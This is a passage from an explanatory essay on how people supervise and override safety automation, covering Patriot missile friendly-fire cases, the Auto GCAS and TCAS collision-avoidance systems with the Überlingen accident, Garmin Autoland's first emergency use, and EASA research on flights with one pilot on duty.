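The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Adding the two friendly aircraft gives two quite different error rates:

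2 ÷ 41,000 ≈ 0.005 per cent of friendly sorties

2 ÷ 11 ≈ 18 per cent of engagements

A supervisor who watches the screen for weeks sees friendly aircraft pass thousands of times without incident and learns to trust the system. At the moment of a launch, however, the relevant figure is the share of engagements that were mistaken, which for Patriot was nearly one in five. Eleven engagements are too few for a precise rate, but the contrast between these two records explains much of the supervisor's difficulty.

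General Michael Vane, then in charge of Army air defence, described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that automation leaves people the rare, hard cases it cannot handle, while taking away the routine work that would have taught them to handle those cases. When something odd appears, the operator must first work out what is going on, and needs a deep understanding of the software to know whether to trust it. Supervision therefore demands more expertise than manual control. After 1991 the Army reduced both the experience of its crews and their training.

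Patriot had operated for years under a requirement for "positive human control", similar to the one in the later US directive on autonomy in weapons. Hawley writes that nobody clearly defined the term and that developers and users treated "a warm body" at the console as sufficient. In his view, a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, whatever its formal mode.

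Hawley is not a neutral judge of what followed, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992. His evidence also comes more from case studies and observation than from controlled experiments. But the Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control, and Hawley does not want to abolish automatic mode. A crew that had to approve every shot could not keep up with a large salvo of ballistic missiles. In 2003 Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened its defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success, so a rule that made every crew hesitate would also have carried risks.

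### A nominal veto

The five questions show how little the right to refuse was worth in practice.

| Question | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| What may the function do? | Classify a track as an anti-radiation missile and support an engagement in self-defence | Fire at a ballistic missile track once a launcher is ready |
| Who can stop it? | The battery crew, by holding fire or aborting the missile | The crews and tactical director, by keeping launchers on standby or aborting the missile |
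| How long do they have? | About a minute (British board) or under ten seconds (Hawley) | Neither account gives a figure; decisions on ballistic missiles often allow only seconds |
| What can they see? | A missile symbol and no IFF reply, without the wider air picture | A ballistic missile track, backed by other stations in Central Command's account |
| Who answers for the result? | No individual; the causes lay in software, equipment, planning and training | In dispute: the Army's board blamed the tactical director, and Hawley the training and command climate |

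Central Command found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had not been negligent, and it disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the F/A-18 case, the Army's board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley called this hindsight, and Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

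These outcomes match the responsibility gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe. The crews accepted responsibility for firing but had learned to overestimate the system. Testers knew that it misclassified tracks, but they did not decide whether to fire. The crews could stop a missile with an abort command but did not know when they should.

### Consent before firing

After the second loss, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire even in self-defence, and the units launched no more missiles in that war. Hawley thought this took Patriot out of the fight, because crews often have no time to request permission to fire at a ballistic missile. According to The National Interest's *Fact*, commanders also barred fully automatic launcher modes and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF. British reviewers recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off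 and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board asked for repairs to Mode 4, safe return corridors for aircraft, and software, displays and training that would give operators more control.

The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, described in Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When it is on, operators must explicitly consent to each engagement, so the system can no longer fire if they do nothing. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, this would probably have prevented the launch, because readying a launcher would not have been enough to fire. It would have done little for the Tornado, because the Patriot operators believed the symbol and chose to fire. The Army also added oversight to the chain of command and began teaching trainees to question the system's classifications.

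Later tests suggest that supervision remained weak. Around 2006, Hawley's team observed a trial of Patriot software meant to correct faults from the war and found that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still frequent. The Army's evaluators concluded that operators needed more training to use the new version than the training standard provided. The Pentagon's director of operational testing, J. Michael Gilmore, made the same criticism after a later test. Hawley's team had demonstrated a course built on repeated practice with difficult cases, but by 2011 units had acquired some of the equipment without adopting the teaching method.

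Identifying aircraft under pressure is also a problem for systems other than Patriot. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence operators, examines the Patriot incidents alongside the shooting down of three airliners: Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 in 2020. Hawley reported in 2017 that Patriot errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. The Army had not substantially lengthened training, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient.

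## Collision avoidance in fighters and airliners

Patriot operators had a veto but little basis for using it. Two collision-avoidance functions divide authority differently. Both run on conventional software and are meant for emergencies too short for deliberation. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a US Air Force fighter that is about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot seconds later. The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners issues an instruction such as "climb", which the pilots normally carry out themselves.

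### The last moment to pull up

Auto GCAS is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a distracted, disoriented or unconscious pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. The company's *Auto GCAS* attributes 26 per cent of Air Force aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Older ground-proximity warnings have greatly reduced such accidents, but *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) notes that they rely on the pilot to act.

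Auto GCAS uses a digital map of terrain heights carried on the aircraft. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) lists the aircraft's position and velocity as the other main inputs. From these, the software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now, and compares that path with the terrain ahead plus a safety buffer. If the path touches the buffered terrain, Auto GCAS rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft will clear the ground. A steep dive alone does not trigger a recovery, because a fighter can dive at a mountain for some time and still have room to pull out.

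*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the developers chose when an automatic recovery should start. They defined "time available" as the time left before even an immediate recovery would scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They then rated the timing, their anxiety and the aggressiveness of the manoeuvre. From the results, the developers set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so an automatic recovery that starts with less time available should not interfere with the pilot.

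For a jet diving at 45 degrees at 250 metres a second, the height lost in that time is:

250 × sin 45° × 1.5 ≈ 265 metres

There is no time to get the pilot's permission before the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) acts. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, ordered him three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin, the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled up harder himself.

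### Why preventing collisions came third

The developers ranked doing no harm as their first requirement, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions last, even though that was the system's purpose. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance, and the detailed requirements help to explain why.

"Do no harm" covers harm that the function itself could cause. For example, a faulty navigation unit might cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Auto GCAS therefore must not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed. It also stays inactive during aerial refuelling, at very low speed and at an excessively high angle of attack. Boeing's original stabiliser function on the 737 MAX lacked a comparable check, so a wrong reading from one sensor could activate it even when a second sensor gave a different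 reading.

Under "do not interfere", the function must stay inactive during landings, and pilots can switch it off. They can also choose between a normal setting and a "min" setting, which shrinks the safety buffers for low flying but gives less protection. The system must announce the start and end of each recovery and record data about it.

A pilot can interrupt a recovery at any time or start one by hand. Hobbs and colleagues list both powers under "do no harm", so the pilot's override takes priority over the function's purpose. This override is much better than the cancel button in the hypothetical engine-fire case. If the pilot does nothing, the system takes the action most likely to save the aircraft, and a pilot who is awake and has a reason to continue on the current flight path can stop it. The override does not help when a pilot who is awake but disoriented cancels a recovery that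 the aircraft needs.

There is also an arithmetical case for the ranking. Suppose one design would prevent 98 per cent of ground collisions but interrupts so many normal manoeuvres that half of all pilots switch it off, while a more reluctant design would prevent 90 per cent and everyone leaves it on. If both groups of pilots face the same risk, the results are:

0.98 × 0.5 = 49 per cent

0.90 × 1 = 90 per cent

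These figures are invented, but a pilot in one psychological study of Auto GCAS raised the concern behind them, saying that a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots turn the system off.

The same reasoning would give a different order for lift doors, an example Hobbs and colleagues mention. A needless reopening does very little harm, while failing to detect a person can cause an injury, so a designer can accept many false alarms to avoid one miss.

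### How pilots came to accept it

Work on Auto GCAS had begun by 1983, more than 30 years before it entered service. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation from the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators, describes "fierce resistance" from pilots despite the lives the system could save. It attributes their later change of attitude to pilot interviews and surveys, a transparent design and repeated revisions.

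Test pilots were the first to fly with the system. Lyons, Ho and colleagues report in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that these pilots' trust depended on the system not activating unnecessarily, on its recovering the aircraft as they would prefer to, and on training that demonstrated its reliability. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) studied the same history from the engineers' side and attributed the system's success to its technical solutions and to a close alignment between the engineering and test-pilot cultures. Both groups were unusually well placed to understand the software, so their trust is weak evidence of whether pilots in an ordinary squadron would trust it.

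Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, then studied Air Force F-16 pilots in the field. Their first year of semi-structured interviews covered how pilots' opinions formed and changed, how well they understood the system, and what stories they had heard about it. A separate survey of 142 active-duty F-16 pilots found only a medium-sized link between how easy they thought the system was to use and how useful they considered it. Interviews and surveys record attitudes, but they do not show how often pilots leave the system on or whether those who interrupt a recovery are right to do so.

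Pilots had a good deal of performance data to go on. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic fly-ups on 103 test flights without a failure. If these had been independent trials under realistic conditions, the true failure rate would very probably be below about 3 ÷ 1,670, or 0.18 per cent. However, test flights are not a random sample of real emergencies, and a count of successful fly-ups does not measure how often the system would activate needlessly in normal flying.

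### Counting the saved

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023), an Air Force Research Laboratory paper, credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s since 2014. Lockheed Martin gives the same totals, but the laboratory's undated web page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, gives 12 pilots and 11 F-16s. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing upgrades to the system on the F-16 but gives no new total.

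Every count of saves depends on judging what would have happened otherwise, which is easy for an unconscious pilot in a dive and harder for one who was awake. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reported that the Air Force Safety Center counted three saves in the F-22, while Lockheed Martin counted one.

In the undisputed case, in June 2020, a disoriented pilot had rolled almost upside down and was accelerating towards the ground when the software took over. In one of the disputed cases, in 2016, the system only sounded an alert and the pilot recovered by himself. The Safety Center still called it a save because he had not known how low he was. The F-22 version uses a fixed minimum altitude that the pilot sets, rather than a changing terrain profile, so an activation does not necessarily mean that a crash was seconds away.

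The official totals are therefore decent evidence that the function works, but they do not show how much it reduces the accident rate. Measuring that would require comparing crashes per flying hour with and without the system, on similar aircraft and missions.

### A monitor for a controller nobody can verify

Auto GCAS is the best-known example of run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor intervenes when a complex controller, human or machine, is about to cross a safety limit. While the complex controller pursues the mission, the monitor checks each command against the state of the aircraft. It lets safe commands through and changes unsafe ones or replaces them with a backup manoeuvre. Hobbs and Li point out that in Auto GCAS the pilot takes the place of the "black box", a controller whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

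The monitor must do more than check whether the aircraft is safe at this moment. Hobbs and colleagues explain this with a car heading for a wall. Every position short of the wall is allowed, but a position is safe only if the car can still stop. With speed v, distance d and maximum braking a, the condition is:

v² ≤ 2ad

A car travelling at 100 miles an hour towards a wall two feet away can no longer avoid hitting it. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it would need about 125 metres to stop. The monitor has to intervene before the car leaves the safe region, because after that no command can prevent the collision. No comparably simple formula exists for an aircraft over mountains, so Auto GCAS simulates its one recovery manoeuvre during flight and checks whether the manoeuvre would still work.

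An engineer using this method can verify the monitor once and does not have to verify it again when the main controller changes. That makes the method attractive for machine-learning controllers, whose behaviour is very hard to prove safe. However, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the aircraft model and covers only the specified limits. Auto GCAS, for example, prevents collisions with the ground but not with other aircraft.

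A sudden switch to a backup manoeuvre is also disruptive. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method on a modified F-16. Their software computes a number between 0 and 1 from the aircraft's distance to the edge of its safe region. At 0 the pilot's commands pass through unchanged, at 1 the backup manoeuvre replaces them, and in between the software blends the two. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the software kept the aircraft within its g-force, altitude and horizontal limits, even when the pilot tried to break them.

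Five flights show that the approach is feasible, but not much more. Blending is less abrupt, but it may be harder to notice. An abrupt roll and a 5 g pull make it obvious that the automation is flying, whereas a pilot whose command takes effect at 60 per cent might reasonably suspect a fault. A blended function would therefore need an especially clear display of how much authority the pilot still has.

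The roles can also be reversed, with the pilot backing up the automation. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses an aircraft flown by a neural network under three monitors. One watches limits such as speed and angle of attack, another handles collision avoidance and a geofence, and the third is a human safety pilot. The collision-avoidance monitor has to act within the pilot's safety thresholds, so the pilot is its backup. This job is difficult because the pilot must notice, in whatever time remains, that both the network and an automatic monitor have failed.

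### Thirty-five seconds and a second pilot

Airliners usually have more time than a diving fighter, but the obstacle is another aircraft with its own crew. As Singletary and colleagues note, airborne collision avoidance supplements air traffic control and needs no equipment on the ground. TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude, and it works out the distance from the delay. It then estimates the time to the closest approach:

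time = distance ÷ closing speed

Two jets flying head-on at a combined 900 knots approach each other at a quarter of a nautical mile per second, so at 8.75 nautical miles they are 35 seconds apart. At cruising altitude, this is about when TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which instructs the crew to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. A traffic advisory usually comes first, to help the crew look for the other aircraft. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend.

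TCAS is designed for a pilot who begins to respond within five seconds, with a moderate pull or push of a quarter of a g, until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute. If 30 seconds remain when the pilot begins a climb, the aircraft gains about 700 feet. If the pilot takes 15 seconds to begin instead of five, it gains only about 460. Boeing similarly allowed four seconds for a pilot to respond to a runaway stabiliser, but a TCAS advisory specifies the manoeuvre, so the crew does not have to diagnose anything.

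### Überlingen

The rules did not make it equally clear which instruction took priority. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev carrying 69 people and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter carrying two were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The Zurich controller responsible for both was working two stations alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled part of his conflict-warning system and his main telephone lines.

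The controller noticed the danger late, and 43 seconds before the collision he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew descended at once. In the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that the advisory was to climb, but another crew member replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who had no display of the advisories, repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended until they collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

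The two TCAS units had coordinated correctly with each other, but neither could coordinate with the controller. The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent by radio only 13 seconds before the impact, and the controller, who was busy with another aircraft, did not take in the report. The Tupolev crew's decision to follow the controller was consistent with their operating manual, which treated TCAS as an additional aid and air traffic control as the more important protection. Germany's accident investigators concluded in 2004 that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

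Seventeen months before the Überlingen collision, a Japan Airlines crew followed a controller's instruction to descend, against a TCAS advisory to climb, and narrowly missed another of the airline's jets. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization made explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if a controller's instruction conflicts with it. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller stops directing that aircraft until the conflict is over. A later version of TCAS is also better at reversing its advisories when one aircraft moves the wrong way.

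This rule gives priority to TCAS, which has more current data on the two aircraft's altitudes and the only coordinated plan. When two fairly reliable sources of commands can disagree, a fixed priority that everyone knows is safer than leaving two crews to choose separately in half a minute, even if TCAS is sometimes wrong.

### Pilots who do not comply, and autopilots that do

A priority rule works only if pilots follow it, and measured compliance has been poor. James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory examined radar recordings of advisories around Boston for *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007). Pilots responded as promptly and strongly as TCAS assumes in only about one case in eight. In roughly five out of eight, they moved in the right direction but more slowly or gently, and in nearly a quarter they moved in the opposite direction.

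These figures are old and come from one busy area. They do not mean that a quarter of advisories nearly ended in a collision, since some of the pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and judged the manoeuvre unnecessary. That judgment can be reasonable, but it is risky because the pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and the other crew is following a plan that depends on both crews complying.

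Airbus introduced an autopilot that flies the advisory itself, first on the A380 in 2009. It removes the pilots' reaction time and applies the expected force, while the pilots watch and can disconnect it to fly by hand. As with Auto GCAS, the default is now that the aircraft performs the avoidance manoeuvre if the crew hesitates. The drawback is that if the advisory is based on bad data, the crew has to recognise the error and intervene within seconds.

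### An advisory from a table

TCAS selects advisories using a long set of rules that engineers wrote and adjusted by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, the designers instead describe how encounters tend to unfold, assign a penalty to each bad outcome, and have a computer work out the best advisory for every situation in advance. The penalty for a collision is far larger than the penalty for an unnecessary alert or a reversed instruction.

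The calculation starts at the closest approach and works backwards. For each state s (which includes the relative altitude, the vertical speeds and the time left) and each possible advisory a, it finds the lowest expected cost:

J(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′) ]

C is the immediate cost of the advisory, P is the probability that the next state will be s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The probabilities allow for pilots who respond late or not at all. The computer stores the cost of each advisory in a large table. In flight, the software estimates the current state, allowing for sensor uncertainty, and selects the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

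The table is produced by optimisation rather than machine learning, and anyone can inspect it. But it contains millions of numbers, and a pilot who asks why the advisory was to descend will not get an answer such as "because the other aircraft was above you". The human reasons are in the penalties assigned to outcomes such as collisions and needless alerts. Somebody has to decide how many needless alerts are acceptable to prevent one collision, and that decision should have a named owner and a written justification.

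A variant for uncrewed aircraft, ACAS Xu, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. It also allows for an automatic response, because a remote pilot's radio link may be slow or fail. Its table is large for a small aircraft's computer, and Hobbs and Li mention work that trained a neural network to reproduce the table in compressed form. This introduces machine learning, and the network might not give the same advice as the table in every state, including those nobody tested.

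### Can taking control serve the pilot?

Auto GCAS and TCAS give the pilot quite different roles:

| Question | Auto GCAS (F-16) | TCAS (airliner) |
|---|---|---|
| What may it do? | Roll upright and pull up at 5 g until the aircraft will clear the ground | Advise a climb, a descent or a limit on vertical speed; some autopilots fly it |
| Who can stop it? | The pilot, by interrupting the recovery or switching the system off | The pilots, by not complying or by disconnecting the autopilot, though the rules require them to follow the advisory |
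| How long do they have? | Under 1.5 seconds of margin when it acts | About 35 seconds at cruising altitude, with five assumed for the reaction |
| What can they see? | Notices on the head-up display at the start and end of a recovery | The other aircraft's relative position, and the advisory on a display and by voice |
| Who answers for the result? | The pilot for the chosen setting and any interruption; the Air Force and the developers for a false or missed recovery | Crews for following advisories; controllers for separation before then; regulators for the priority rule |

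At first sight, a function that overrules a pilot's hand on the stick takes away the pilot's control. The student over Arizona is a strong counterexample. His aircraft was obeying the last commands of a man who was no longer conscious, and those commands served no purpose of his. He wanted to finish the training flight and land. Auto GCAS responded to that standing reason when he could not, which is what tracking requires, and soon afterwards he was flying again. (A system that lands the aircraft after a pilot is incapacitated has to take over far more, and for far longer.)

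The argument is weaker when the pilot is conscious. A fighter pilot may have a good reason to fly lower than the designers expected, and a recovery then serves what the designers assumed the pilot wanted. The "min" setting, the off switch and the pilot's ability to interrupt a recovery exist for this case. Without them, the software would still save unconscious pilots, but it would be much harder to describe it as the pilot's own tool.

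The Air Force also has a financial interest in Auto GCAS. Air Combat Command reports that, according to the research behind the decision to install it, every dollar spent returns $65 in preserved aircraft. A second before impact, the pilot and the Air Force both want to avoid the crash. Their interests might conflict if the Air Force used the same technology to forbid hard manoeuvres that wear out the airframe, and a pilot would then have reason to object even if the software worked perfectly.

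At Überlingen, both crews wanted to avoid a collision, and TCAS gave them instructions that would have prevented one. This failed because both crews had to follow the instructions, and an air traffic controller who had authority over them but could not see the TCAS instructions was directing one of the crews. A fighter pilot who interrupts Auto GCAS usually risks one aircraft, but an airline crew that departs from a TCAS advisory can make the other crew's correct response fail.

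## Emergency landing systems and airliners with one pilot

Garmin Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft, keeps control until the aircraft has stopped on a runway, whereas Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot within seconds. Autoland runs on conventional software and is meant for emergencies when nobody aboard can fly. Manufacturers also want automation to do part of a pilot's job on airliners, so that one pilot could fly alone during cruise or, eventually, for the whole flight.

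### From the button to the runway

Thurber, in *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, describes how the system works:

1. A pilot or passenger presses a button. Autoland can also start by itself if the pilot does not touch the controls for a certain time or if the cabin loses pressure.
2. The software selects a suitable airport by Garmin's criteria and flies there.
3. A synthetic voice announces the emergency, the chosen runway and the expected landing time. It broadcasts on the international emergency frequency and on the airport's own.
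4. Near the airport, Autoland lowers the flaps and landing gear. It then lands and brakes to a stop.
5. It shuts down the engines, leaving the aircraft on the runway.

A pilot who recovers can cancel the emergency landing by disconnecting the autopilot. The pilot must then take over every task at once, because the system has no setting in which, for example, the pilot chooses the airport and the software flies the aircraft. The system does not check whether the pilot is fit to fly, and people short of oxygen often feel capable before they are. A lockout would keep an impaired pilot from taking over, but it could also prevent a healthy pilot from overriding a faulty system.

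### The first emergency use

On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. According to its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the emergency descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically. Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed there safely.

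Neither pilot was incapacitated. They left Autoland engaged and monitored it, ready to take over if it malfunctioned. Buffalo River's chief executive said they did so because of cloud, mountains, icing, an unexplained loss of pressure, and the "binary (all-or-nothing)" design of the emergency systems. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* mentions some initial confusion before the crew settled on monitoring.

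Meanwhile, Autoland was announcing "pilot incapacitation" on the radio. Another pilot heard someone, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the pressure loss on the emergency frequency and then go silent. The tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and kept other traffic away. The FAA said only that the pilot had lost communication and that an emergency landing system had activated, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025).

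The broadcast was false because Autoland had responded to cabin pressure and did not measure the pilots' condition. It did no harm here, since a controller would clear the runway whatever the pilots' condition. But a message such as "emergency landing system active, crew condition unknown" would have been accurate and given controllers a reason to keep listening for a human voice.

This landing is good evidence that Autoland can complete a real emergency flight in bad weather, in an aircraft that King Air Magazine dates to 1984. But the account of the crew's reasoning comes from their employer, and one success is not enough to estimate a failure rate. The landing also did not test the case Garmin built the system for, in which a passenger presses the button and nobody aboard can correct a mistake.

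### Why manufacturers want fewer pilots in the cockpit

European rules require two pilots on large airliners, and long flights carry extra pilots so that the crew can rest in turn. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), there would be only two pilots, and one would sleep during cruise while the other flew alone. Single-pilot operations (SiPO) would have one pilot from take-off to landing.

Manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to fly long periods of cruise alone, given new procedures, training and some additional systems. Airbus's 2022 design aims include detecting pilot incapacitation and drowsiness, reducing workload, giving more help with system failures and allowing a safe lavatory break. On some flights, pilots already rest at the controls for up to 45 minutes while a colleague flies alone. Many also admit to falling asleep unintentionally,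 so scheduled sleep might be an improvement.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a research consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to test whether flights with one pilot on duty could be as safe as flights with two. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) then compared one-pilot cruise with normal flight in scenarios such as smoke, fuel leaks and storms.

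### Alone with a sick passenger, then a failed system

In the larger experiment, reported in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), nine crews each flew two flights in an Airbus A350 simulator. On one flight, a passenger fell ill, seemed to improve and then had a heart attack. On the other, two hydraulic systems failed in succession. The captain was resting on both flights, and the flying pilot, usually a first officer, had to decide when to call for help.

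Workload in the medical case was mostly modest, with a median mental demand of 3 out of 10 while the pilot was alone. The hydraulic failures were harder, and three of the nine flying pilots gave ratings between 8 and 10. All nine carried out the failure checklist correctly, but several said this depended on the A350's automation and that an older Airbus would have been much more difficult. One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed only because a second warning sounded.

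The pilots handled the judgments around the checklist less well. In eight of the 18 flights, the pilot diverted to another airport without waiting for the captain to return and recover, and four of those crews later changed that decision. One pilot headed for Lisbon after overlooking that crosswinds had closed its airport. He noticed the mistake while explaining his decision to the captain, the kind of check that a lone pilot lacks.

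Pilots found it stressful to decide when to wake a resting colleague. In the medical case, four pilots called the captain early, and five waited until the heart attack. Many worried about waking a superior without good reason. They also feared that airlines would plan longer flights around these rest periods, so that an interrupted rest could prevent a flight from reaching its destination.

### The first half hour after waking

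People think less clearly just after waking, an effect called sleep inertia that can last up to 35 minutes. The A350 crews therefore had a rule that for the first 15 minutes after returning, the captain could watch and listen but not act or join decisions. Captains broke this rule in 11 of the 18 flights. They had spent the rest period awake in a briefing room or coffee bar, so the rule may have seemed more artificial than it would after real sleep. Still, a captain is legally responsible for the aircraft and is unlikely to stay uninvolved during a double hydraulic failure.

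Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, let pilots sleep in an A320 simulator. Five crews arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours' sleep. Two crews completed a planned rest of two and a half hours, during which the resting pilots slept for 99 minutes on average. In the other three crews, the flying pilot had to wake the resting pilot early because an airport closed, and an engine caught fire about four minutes after the resting pilot woke.

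The interrupted crews took about as long as the others to press the engine-fire button (1.0 minute versus 0.9). This is weak reassurance, because sleep inertia generally affects accuracy more than speed, and a comparison of three interrupted crews with two others could detect only a very large difference. One of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to act, and his colleague had to do both jobs.

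Fatigue in the pilot who stayed awake may be an equally serious problem. Four of the five flying pilots reported high fatigue, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The experiment had no comparison flight with both pilots on duty, and the pilots could not have coffee or snacks, so it cannot show how much of the fatigue came from being alone. However, it raises the possibility of an emergency in which one pilot is drowsy and the other has just woken.

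Some emergencies leave no time to recover. After a rapid pressure loss at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask within that time.

### What the second pilot notices

Complete medical incapacitation occurs on airliners less than once per million flight hours. *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) compares this rate with a survey in which pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, or 2,000 times per million. The survey figure is rough because "subtle" was not defined and the responses probably included heavy fatigue, but a detector that recognised only collapsed pilots would miss nearly all of these cases.

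A second pilot is quite good at noticing when the other is incapacitated. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation, with a range from 30 seconds to four minutes. A flight attendant who looked in every 15 minutes would arrive, on average, seven and a half minutes after the incapacitation began, and might not recognise confused behaviour. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew. Eye trackers can detect drowsiness, but sunglasses and changing light may stop them from working, and researchers found no instrument that measures every kind of impairment.

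Accident data from the 1980s show how much a second pilot can matter. In US charter and other on-demand flying, 32 pilot incapacitations led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. On scheduled airlines, pilots were incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot landed safely every time. However, the two groups flew very different aircraft, and the data predate Autoland, which might have saved some of the single-pilot flights.

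Cross-checking is harder to replace. Software can compare a typed landing distance with the runway's length, but the researchers found no technical or procedural substitute for a colleague who questions a decision. Toilet breaks are also an obstacle, because healthy pilots need one roughly every two hours and the rest periods studied lasted two and a half.

The A350 crews wanted an independent recommendation of where to divert, automatic entry of system failures into the landing calculation, and a software check before any irreversible action. Rutten and colleagues also considered it essential that the autopilot keep working after serious failures. These changes would make a lone pilot more capable, but they would help two pilots just as much.

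### A pilot on the ground

If an airliner has only one pilot for the whole flight, no second pilot can be woken to help. In a preliminary study of such flights, Rutten and colleagues consider replacing the second pilot with a trained cabin crew member, automation or a ground operator. In every case, the aircraft must be able to keep itself safe and land if the pilot becomes incapacitated, so in practice it must be able to fly autonomously. The pilot would then be useful only for unforeseen decisions, and would have to make them after hours of monitoring an aircraft that rarely requires a decision.

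In SAFELAND, a European research concept, a ground operator assists after the only pilot aboard becomes incapacitated, so a qualified person still takes part in the difficult decisions. The division of work resembles the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues. Equipment on the aircraft senses the pilot's condition and keeps the flight stable, the ground operator helps analyse the situation and decide where to land, and the aircraft's automation carries out the decision.

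The arrangement depends on a radio link that must be reliable and secure against attack. Someone must also decide in advance when authority passes to the ground, and whether a pilot who regains consciousness can reclaim it. An operator assigned to a single flight throughout would save no labour compared with a second pilot aboard, so the economic case requires each operator to look after several aircraft. Such an operator may be bored for hours and then have to understand an unfamiliar emergency within minutes.

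### The regulator's finding

Rutten and colleagues concluded in their final report that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated" for cruise with one pilot. This conclusion reflects missing evidence and leaves open whether a future cockpit could meet that standard. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they were developing, so the researchers could not assess them, and the manufacturers cannot yet claim that these systems achieve equivalent safety.

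Pilots' unions drew a stronger conclusion from the result. In a statement carried by Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, called it "a clear validation" of its safety concerns and warned against compromising safety for "commercial convenience". Flyer reported that the European Cockpit Association said the idea had stalled for the time being. Unions have an interest in protecting jobs, as manufacturers do in selling aircraft, but the unions' main objections, about incapacitation and cross-checking, match the researchers' findings.

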